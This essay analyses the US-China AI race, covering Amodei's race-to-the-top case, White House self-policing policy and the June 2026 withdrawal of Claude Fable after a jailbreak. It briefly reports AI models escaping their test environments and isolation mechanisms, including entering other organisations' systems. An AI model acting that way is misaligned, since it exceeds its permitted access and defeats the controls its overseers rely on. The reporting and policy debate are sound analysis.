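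The best evidence for the idea is the spread of safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic was the first developer to publish one, that 11 other companies followed, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. The example clearly spread, but it is harder to tell whether recruits and customers were the reason, since the account of their influence comes from Amodei and includes no figures. He has also pointed to regulation as a cause, telling ChinaTalk that a responsible company makes careless ones look bad to regulators, so the mere threat of a law can improve behaviour. In the same interview he acknowledged that companies differ in how well they keep to the frameworks they adopt.

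Amodei doesn't expect the mechanism to work between the United States and China. One law can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but no authority can bind both governments. He would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, but he doesn't rely on that happening.

Amodei says a race to the top works better when the careful company leads, because it then has more influence over the others, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A stronger Claude gives OpenAI a new score to beat and gives Moonshot better answers to learn from. Amodei says Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly and has at times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, when the careful company isn't in front. That weakens the case for leading. If a close second could spread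 most of the same practices, the extra influence of first place might not justify speeding up the field, and Amodei offers no way to compare the two.

### Would the leader spend its lead on care?

The size of a developer's lead determines how long it can stop without falling behind. After a six-month stop, a developer that was 24 months ahead would still lead by 18 months, and one that was 12 months ahead would lead by six. At the 93-day gap of early December 2026, a six-month stop by Anthropic would put Moonshot about three months ahead if Moonshot kept advancing at Anthropic's previous pace. Moonshot would gain less if it depended on distillation, because it would have no new Anthropic models to copy.

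The calculation leaves out the race among American companies. A two-year lead over Moonshot gives Anthropic no extra time if OpenAI is three weeks behind. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework to handle the race among companies in democracies. In a footnote to the April 2025 essay, he had earlier been "quite skeptical" that even those companies could slow down to address risk, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe.

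So the promise that leading developers will be careful depends on domestic law as much as on export controls, and governments can impose the controls without passing the law. The United States did roughly this in the autumn of 2026, when it tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad while its safety accord with American developers remained voluntary. In November, Amodei was still setting out principles that a law on frontier AI might follow.

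In the good scenario of the *2028* paper, the American lead is long and "growing", and it helps the United States deter enemies, win customers and set international rules. These benefits are reasons to keep the lead rather than use it up by slowing down. A lead can grow while the leader is being careful, provided the rival slows down even more. If American developers worked at three-quarters of their usual speed and chip controls held Chinese developers to half of theirs, the gap would widen by three months' worth of progress every year. But the argument doesn't require the leader to choose three-quarters speed over full speed. The six months that Amodei mentioned to ChinaTalk were an example, and neither he nor Anthropic has proposed a rule for how much of a lead developers must give up to be careful.

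It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He questions why a better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy and engineering talent, areas in which Chhabra testified that China has real advantages. Amodei's picture of Marines and swordsmen assumes a three-year gap, yet he had told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible. Even a two-year lead would require protecting model weights from Chinese spies for that long, which he called "quite challenging". Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength. Amodei's answer is the time that the lead is meant to provide, so the objection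 is strongest if the leader never uses that time.

Anthropic's safety rules show how hard it is for a leading developer to commit itself to restraint. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A rewrite in February 2026 removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives as the reason that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Askell and colleagues described this collective action problem in 2019, and a secure lead over China would solve only part of it.

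Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who pushed for the rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its promises if competitors didn't make similar ones. But it also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others didn't. Rivals that copy a leader's safeguards can also copy its exceptions, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

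Anthropic's current policy still includes a conditional promise. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what competitors do from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company aims to follow the stricter measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Holding back Moonshot would not meet that condition while OpenAI and Google remained free to proceed without those measures.

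## The view that the United States should press ahead and let companies police themselves

Amodei wants export controls to hold back Chinese developers and a law to restrain American ones. President Trump's administration also wants to beat China, but it thinks heavy regulation at home would make the United States lose its lead. It prefers that American companies build and sell AI as fast as they can, take responsibility for their own safety, and voluntarily show the government some models early. Yet in June 2026 the same administration forced an American company to withdraw its two best models.

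### The case for speed

The Trump administration set out its position in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. In the foreword, which Ernest Chiang reproduces on his website, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Under the plan, which the AI policy archive AGORA holds as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), federal agencies should find and remove rules that hinder AI, and consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI funding. Developers should decide whether to publish a model's weights, though the administration wants more American open-weight models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier.

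The plan also supports safety research. The administration accepts that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it recommends government programmes on interpretability, controlling models and making them harder to attack. It wants CAISI and other agencies to get better at testing models, but it doesn't propose requiring models to pass those tests before release.

The main argument for this approach is that an American law slows only American companies. Trump acted on this argument in May 2026, when he pulled a draft order on frontier models. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), he reportedly feared that the order would make it harder for American developers to compete with Chinese models. The draft would have asked American developers to share their most capable models with the government for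 up to 90 days before release, a delay that could erase almost all of Moonshot's 93-day lag.

That comparison overstates the harm, because a review delays a model's release but not the research behind it. While officials test one model, the developer can train the next. It loses sales and users in the meantime, but its best private model stays as far ahead of Moonshot's as before. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause in training than against a test before release.

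The plan gives another reason to doubt that a few weeks matter so much. The administration says the main bottleneck to benefiting from AI is slow adoption, especially by large organisations such as hospitals, and it wants American industry to develop a "try-first" culture. If hospitals take years to adopt the models they can already buy, getting the newest one a month later will make little difference to them. A month's delay could matter a great deal in hacking, where an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears.

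A second argument is that licensing favours large firms. Lawyers, security staff and months of waiting cost a start-up about as much as they cost Google, which can spread the expense over far more revenue. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, praised Trump's eventual order for not requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. But in the centre's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, he also warned that even a voluntary review could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies and gives future administrations too much leverage. The danger is smaller if the rules cover only frontier models, since few small companies can afford to train one. It grows if officials set the threshold low or fail to raise it as ordinary models improve.

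Supporters of self-policing also argue that companies should answer for what they make. A developer knows its model better than any official does, and it loses customers if the model misbehaves. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the White House gathering in September that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu reported. Pressure from customers works well for faults they notice, but less well when, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, the people harmed never bought the product. The administration's answer to deliberate misuse is to punish the criminal. In his June order, Trump directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can do little about hackers in countries that won't extradite them, and nothing about a model that breaks into computers without instructions.

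### Early access without a licence

Twelve days after pulling the draft, Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It calls for the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to build a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it next. These might be power grid operators or banks, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had it.

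All of this is voluntary. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or other permission for releasing a model. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces this disclaimer to a dispute over whether a voluntary review would stay voluntary. Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to take part. Anthropic called the order an important step for American leadership in AI.

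The voluntary design limits what the reviews can achieve. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers, even though the policy is meant partly to protect American technology from theft. The test measures only hacking and leaves out the other three dangers that Amodei wants outside experts to test for: biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

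Others objected to how much discretion officials would have. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order gives the executive broad power and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A classified test is harder for a company to prepare for or challenge in court than a published threshold.

### The White House accord

The clearest expression of self-policing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon did not sign.

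The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in detail:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It watches for risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to ensure that models don't enter outside systems in unintended ways.
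- **An internal checking team.** Its members test whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent assessor also tests whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company repairs any faults.

Companies have long controlled their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal auditors, outside auditors and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires outside audits for American companies listed on a stock exchange, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The AI accord has no penalty for a company that skips a layer. It also doesn't limit how fast developers may train or release models, or set a level of danger at which they must stop. Even if an auditor reported that the controls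 had failed, the board could keep the model on sale.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that leading developers' existing controls don't always work. OpenAI had disclosed in August that one of its models got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet before a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. The accord could still help if it brings outside auditors into companies that had none, or gives their directors a duty they had avoided. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might spread good practice without any of them having to act alone.

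Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei, who had signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reports that Sacks treated the matter as settled. The text is consistent with both views, since it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow but commits the companies to the measures either way. Amodei sees the accord as useful mainly if a law later makes it compulsory, while Sacks thinks its success would make such a law unnecessary.

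### Nearly three weeks without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. Fable and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against hacking, some of which Anthropic lifts in Mythos for selected users. Within days, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

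Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a formal order under export control law to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off Fable for everyone.

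The government gave several reasons for the export controls. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the loss of trust that led to the controls, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

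Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the order to fears, familiar to supporters of denial, that China could obtain the model's abilities, possibly by distilling it. A jailbroken Fable might give a foreign intelligence service much of what Anthropic was reserving for approved users of Mythos.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the size of the danger, describing the jailbreak as narrow and essentially a matter of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours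 attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

Anthropic doubted that anyone could currently make a model immune to every jailbreak. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people who used them, partly by keeping customers' data for 30 days. It argued that requiring companies to withdraw any model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. The argument is persuasive if the weakness was as small as Anthropic said. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the officials, who had seen Amazon's findings, believed they had proof of a threat.

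The government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on both models four days later. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the technique, and it restored access on 1 July.

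### A licence in all but name

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly in late June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. The government cleared a broad launch in early July.

Nobody used export controls against OpenAI, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of such controls is enough. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he describes how the government now influences the standards that frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the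 same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in Lawfare that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to a secret power with no clear limits. A president could use it to give one political party early access to a model, or to hold back one company's release while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner wants Congress to require public reasons and court review.

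"Licensing" fairly describes the effect on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but the system differs from an ordinary licence. A drug company knows which trials it must run and can appeal if a regulator refuses approval. Frontier developers have no comparable public standard, and another administration could drop the practice without changing any law. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, was more hopeful and thought the lifting of the controls indicated that there was "now a process for standards of the US models".

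The administration could answer that its conduct fits its philosophy better than critics admit. It leaves companies alone until it sees a specific threat to national security, then uses powers it already has. Officials say they tried persuasion first and lifted the order once Anthropic had cooperated. The policy is coherent, but it isn't self-policing, because officials overrode the company's judgement of its own model when they disagreed with it.

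### What a company risks when it asks for denial

Anthropic had spent more than a year asking for export controls against Chinese companies. In June the government applied such controls to Anthropic and extended them to every foreign national.

This was possible because governments deny technology to a rival by controlling the supplier. Washington has no authority over Moonshot's engineers in Beijing, but it can tell an American company whom it may serve. When the product is a chip, the company can keep selling it to permitted buyers. A cloud model is harder to limit to permitted users, since foreigners use it everywhere and may help build it, so an order against foreign access can force the company to withdraw the model completely within hours. The government also needed no new law, and its existing power gave Anthropic none of the protections the company says it wants. Anthropic says officials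 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A company's relations with the government can also affect how much it fears such a power. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its AI in their work for the armed forces, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted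 that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the June order, and the jailbreak is enough to explain the order. But a company considering whether to refuse a military request can't be sure that officials will keep the two matters separate. The Pentagon case is especially troubling for people who hope that government power will make developers more careful, because the government punished a company for limiting how its models could be used.

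None of this refutes the case for denying rivals the technology. A company might reasonably accept the risk of an occasional recall if it thinks an authoritarian government would otherwise get powerful AI first. But it should consider that risk when deciding whether to support controls, and it has a strong reason to ask that they include published criteria and a right of appeal.

### Did the control make anyone safer?

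The June order brought some safety benefits. Anthropic blocked a technique that it had been unwilling to treat as urgent, and promised to report malicious use. OpenAI let selected organisations use GPT-5.6 for a short period before releasing it to the public. Other developers learned that the government would act on a jailbreak, which gives them a reason to test their safeguards more thoroughly.

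It is much less certain how much harm the withdrawal prevented. A source at Anthropic told Reuters that developers had already repaired the weaknesses found with the jailbreak. If GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses, attackers had an alternative while Fable was unavailable. Honest users also lost the model, including any who were using it to repair their own software. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some of them complained after its return that it performed worse. The new safeguard may not have been the cause, but a filter that blocks attackers can easily block defenders too, since both need to find the same flaws.

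Controls on release also miss dangers that arise earlier. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic's had entered other organisations' systems. A government that examines a finished model 30 days before launch may be too late to prevent such an accident. The first layer of the September accord addresses this risk only through promises that the companies enforce themselves.

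Harris also asked what the administration would do about equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 within weeks partly answered him, because no export order can recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded. The government can therefore act fastest against the developers that already cooperate with it, and an American recall protects the public only until an open-weight model matches the recalled one.

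## The view that race talk and calls for restriction protect the leading companies

Anthropic and OpenAI warn officials about powerful open-weight models, and they also lose customers to those models. Critics in several countries, on both the left and the right, suspect that talk of a race with China and the restrictions the leading companies request mainly protect those companies. They object that the companies with the most to gain are defining both the danger and the remedy, though few of these critics think AI is harmless.

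### The race as a shield against regulation

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that the idea of an arms race helps American AI developers by bringing them government support and letting them treat any call for accountability as an attack on the national interest. The institute says the idea also makes these companies look too important to fail, so officials may feel obliged to rescue them if their huge investments go wrong.

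The institute traces this argument about China back to the mid-2010s. Opponents of regulation used it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. More recently, companies have also used it to ask for favours. OpenAI threatened to move its business abroad if the US government did not support it enough, and it called a broad right to train on copyrighted work a matter of national security. Yet OpenAI also objects when Chinese companies train on its models' answers. The legal questions differ, but OpenAI would benefit from loose rules on training with copyrighted work and strict rules on training with its models' answers.

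This history shows that companies made the argument, but whether it defeated the bills is harder to establish. Trump's withdrawal of the draft order on frontier models in May 2026 is a clearer sign of the argument's influence. The AI Now Institute also doubts that the country gains much from protecting its biggest companies, since past national monopolies did not reliably produce competitiveness or lasting jobs.

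The argument fits Anthropic less well. In 2025 the company opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. A developer that wanted only to avoid regulation would have supported the ban. Critics therefore tend to accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation that suits it.

### Warnings that suit the seller

In November 2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models were reducing their commercial advantage. Developers charge by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In July, Fortune (2026) put the price of a million tokens of output at $50 for Claude Fable, compared with $15 for Kimi K3 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, both Chinese models. The delivery company DoorDash was already giving simpler work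 to a Kimi model, and the coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its own agent.

People who disagree about much else are suspicious of the American labs' motives. David Sacks has warned of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes rules to protect its established companies. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, makes a similar charge in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*. He accepts that China is a threat and supports action against chip smuggling and distillation, but he thinks Anthropic uses the threat to justify rules that only it could easily follow. He argues that most businesses don't need the best model, and that protecting the most advanced American models will not stop a Chinese model from winning customers if it does 80% of the work at 20% of the cost.

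Restrictions would also harm people outside the contest. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would do the most harm to companies that can't afford the largest American labs' fees. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a worry that treating distillation as theft could restrict even open-weight models whose makers hadn't copied anyone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed ones.

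Some technology analysts add that guarding Anthropic's servers is Anthropic's job. Every online business has to deal with fake accounts and floods of unwanted traffic, and a company that can identify a distillation campaign should be able to block it. This is a fair objection to asking the government for help with detection. It is a weaker objection to asking for penalties, since Anthropic can close an account but can't punish the company behind it, which may open another.

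### Should the company in front set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, criticizes Amodei's September 2026 call to slow frontier AI development. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning that competition. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei had not delayed the sale despite his concern.

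Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise any that hinder it. For example, Amodei wants the government to require every developer to carry out the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

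Karpf's best example is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If it pays evaluators similar salaries, they will depend on the company they are judging. If a nonprofit pays them a fifth as much, many will eventually apply to join Anthropic. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

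The Enron comparison partly undermines Karpf's remedy. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid that auditor, Arthur Andersen. A law requiring evaluators would therefore not be enough if developers still hired them. Funding evaluators through a public body or a levy on the industry would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### What Chinese officials reply

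China's government rejects the accusation of copying and says the United States is protecting its own position. On 27 July 2026, eleven days after Kimi K3 came out, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that the American claims had no evidence or legal basis. The ministry cited the very short interval between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones as proof of Chinese ability, but successful distillation would also produce a short interval.

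The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies distil Chinese models. The claim has some support, as Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. However, Moonshot gives away Kimi K2.5's weights, while Anthropic forbids using Claude's answers this way.

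Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed an American intelligence advisory on distillation as smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

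Chinese commentators see the same motive behind the calls for a slowdown. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), one analyst described the calls as a way for the leading companies to turn a short-term advantage into lasting barriers. The newspaper noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company had promised Amazon more than $100 billion for computing over ten years. These financial facts deserve attention, but the newspaper also takes a side. It reported proudly that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and American restrictions could reduce that share.

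### Self-interested, insincere or mistaken?

Critics often fail to separate three claims: that calls for restriction serve the companies' interests, that the companies don't believe their own warnings, and that the policies are wrong. The first claim is well supported, at least when closed developers call for action against Chinese rivals, but the other two don't follow from it.

A company can profit from a policy and sincerely believe in it, as Karpf thinks Amodei does. The timing that Stokel-Walker notes doesn't show whether a company is sincere either. A Chinese model becomes a commercial threat when it gets good enough to replace Claude, which is also when its hacking ability becomes a serious danger, so an honest company and a cynical one would raise the alarm at about the same time.

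Anthropic calls for a slowdown while continuing at full speed, which shows that it values its own position more than whatever safety it could gain by slowing down alone. This does not prove that Anthropic is insincere, because the collective action problem constrains sincere companies too.

Another reason self-interest doesn't show that a policy is bad is that companies can profit from opposite positions on it. Nvidia opposes chip controls, which reduce its sales, while Anthropic supports the controls, which weaken its Chinese competitors. If profiting from a position made it wrong, the controls would be both good and bad policy. Those who defend open models have interests too. *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Su, 2026) reports a July letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others, and Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who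 wants to run such a model.

A company's interests matter most when the public has to take its word for something. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how many fraudulent accounts it found, so its incentive to exaggerate is a good reason to want independent confirmation. Its interests matter less when judging an argument that a two-year lead would allow more safety testing, because anyone can examine the reasoning.

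### Objections that don't depend on motive

Several critics of denying rivals frontier technology leave the companies' motives aside. Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* for the Toda Peace Institute, welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but objects to his proposed coalition of democracies. Ryan argues that an engineered disease would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Preventing it would require inspections wherever the danger was, including in countries the coalition excludes, which have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. He points out that poorer countries, which often have weak hospitals and cyber defences, appear in Amodei's plan only as possible recipients of benefits.

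Ryan's model is nuclear arms control, which brought rivals into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its system of inspections. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI, and a body broader than any one coalition to be able to restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that agreeing on inspections can be very hard. In 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of negotiations on verifying the ban on biological weapons.

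The nuclear treaty combines denial with broad cooperation, so it isn't evidence that the two are incompatible. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. In return, those members get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament. A similar bargain on AI would need to offer China and poorer countries something they valued. China would have to give up much of its surveillance system to join Amodei's coalition.

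The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that China would have no reason to sign an agreement that guaranteed long-term American dominance, since it could do better by competing without one. On this view, the United States can't get China to agree to a mutual slowdown in a deal that also holds China back. Bauschard writes that Beijing could target Taiwan if it decided to act before an American lead became permanent.

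The China scholar Samm Sacks makes a narrower objection to restricting Chinese models. According to Semafor, she argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. This is a good answer to the fear that user data will end up in China, because an American company can run Kimi on its own machines, but it doesn't address the risk that a criminal will use the same model to break into networks.

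### What would count as evidence of concern?

A company's action is good evidence of concern only if a purely self-interested company would have been unlikely to take it. As a made-up example, suppose an observer initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If a sincere company would have a 90% chance of supporting some law and a self-interested one an 80% chance, Anthropic's support raises the probability that it is sincere only to 53%. If those chances are 60% and 10%, its support raises the probability to 86%. This is why an action that hurts a company's own interests is much better evidence of sincerity.

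Anthropic's defenders point first to its support for rules that would bind it too. The Decoder notes that it backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and now wants mandatory outside testing. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI chose a milder version. Karpf's objection applies here, since a developer that already tests its models would spend less to comply with such a rule than its rivals would. But the California law does little to hold back small competitors. Amodei says it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Moonshot's adviser put the company's recurring revenue at more than $200 million a year in 2026, so the law might well have exempted Moonshot too.

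The cost of refusing Chinese customers was clearer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that meant $200–300 million a year, it was about 3–4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $7 billion one month later. No other American AI company had imposed such a limit. However, the ban also made it harder for Chinese rivals to distil Claude and strengthened Anthropic's case in Washington, so the company got some commercial benefit in return.

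Amodei has also been willing to anger Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic and, as Semafor noted, is a major investor in it. At Davos in January 2026 he called the sale of Nvidia chips to China "crazy". Anthropic risked more when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. The refusal could have lost it a $200 million agreement, and Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Fortune (2026) listed as fellow Pentagon contractors, stood to pick up the work. A company interested only in beating its competitors would probably have given in. The episode is strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose money for a principle, but the principle concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives for supporting chip controls.

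In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Karpf expects this kind of revision whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, though the reason Anthropic gave is also consistent with real concern.

Better evidence would come from Anthropic supporting measures that hurt it more than its rivals. It could support a limit on training that applied first to whichever company was ahead, or evaluators it neither chose nor paid. It could ask for the same scrutiny of distillation by American companies as by Chinese ones. Lobbying records would also help. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a New York Assembly member said that technology companies have long told the public one thing while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Self-interest alone would be a much less convincing explanation if a developer's lobbyists privately pushed for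 the strict bill its chief executive praises in public, even after a weaker one became available.

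## What the mathematical models of the race show

All four views depend on a guess about how a developer behaves when a rival is close behind. Economists and AI researchers have turned such guesses into games, in which each player does whatever is best for itself given what the others do. A game shows which assumptions a conclusion needs, though it can't predict what Anthropic or Moonshot will do next year. In most of the games published between 2013 and 2026, more competitors mean more danger. A longer lead makes the leader more careful in only some of the games, and that effect is the main safety argument for denying rivals technology.

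### When a longer lead makes the leader safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the simplest of these games. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a *safety level*, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

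A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or *enmity*, is how much the team minds a rival's safe win. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

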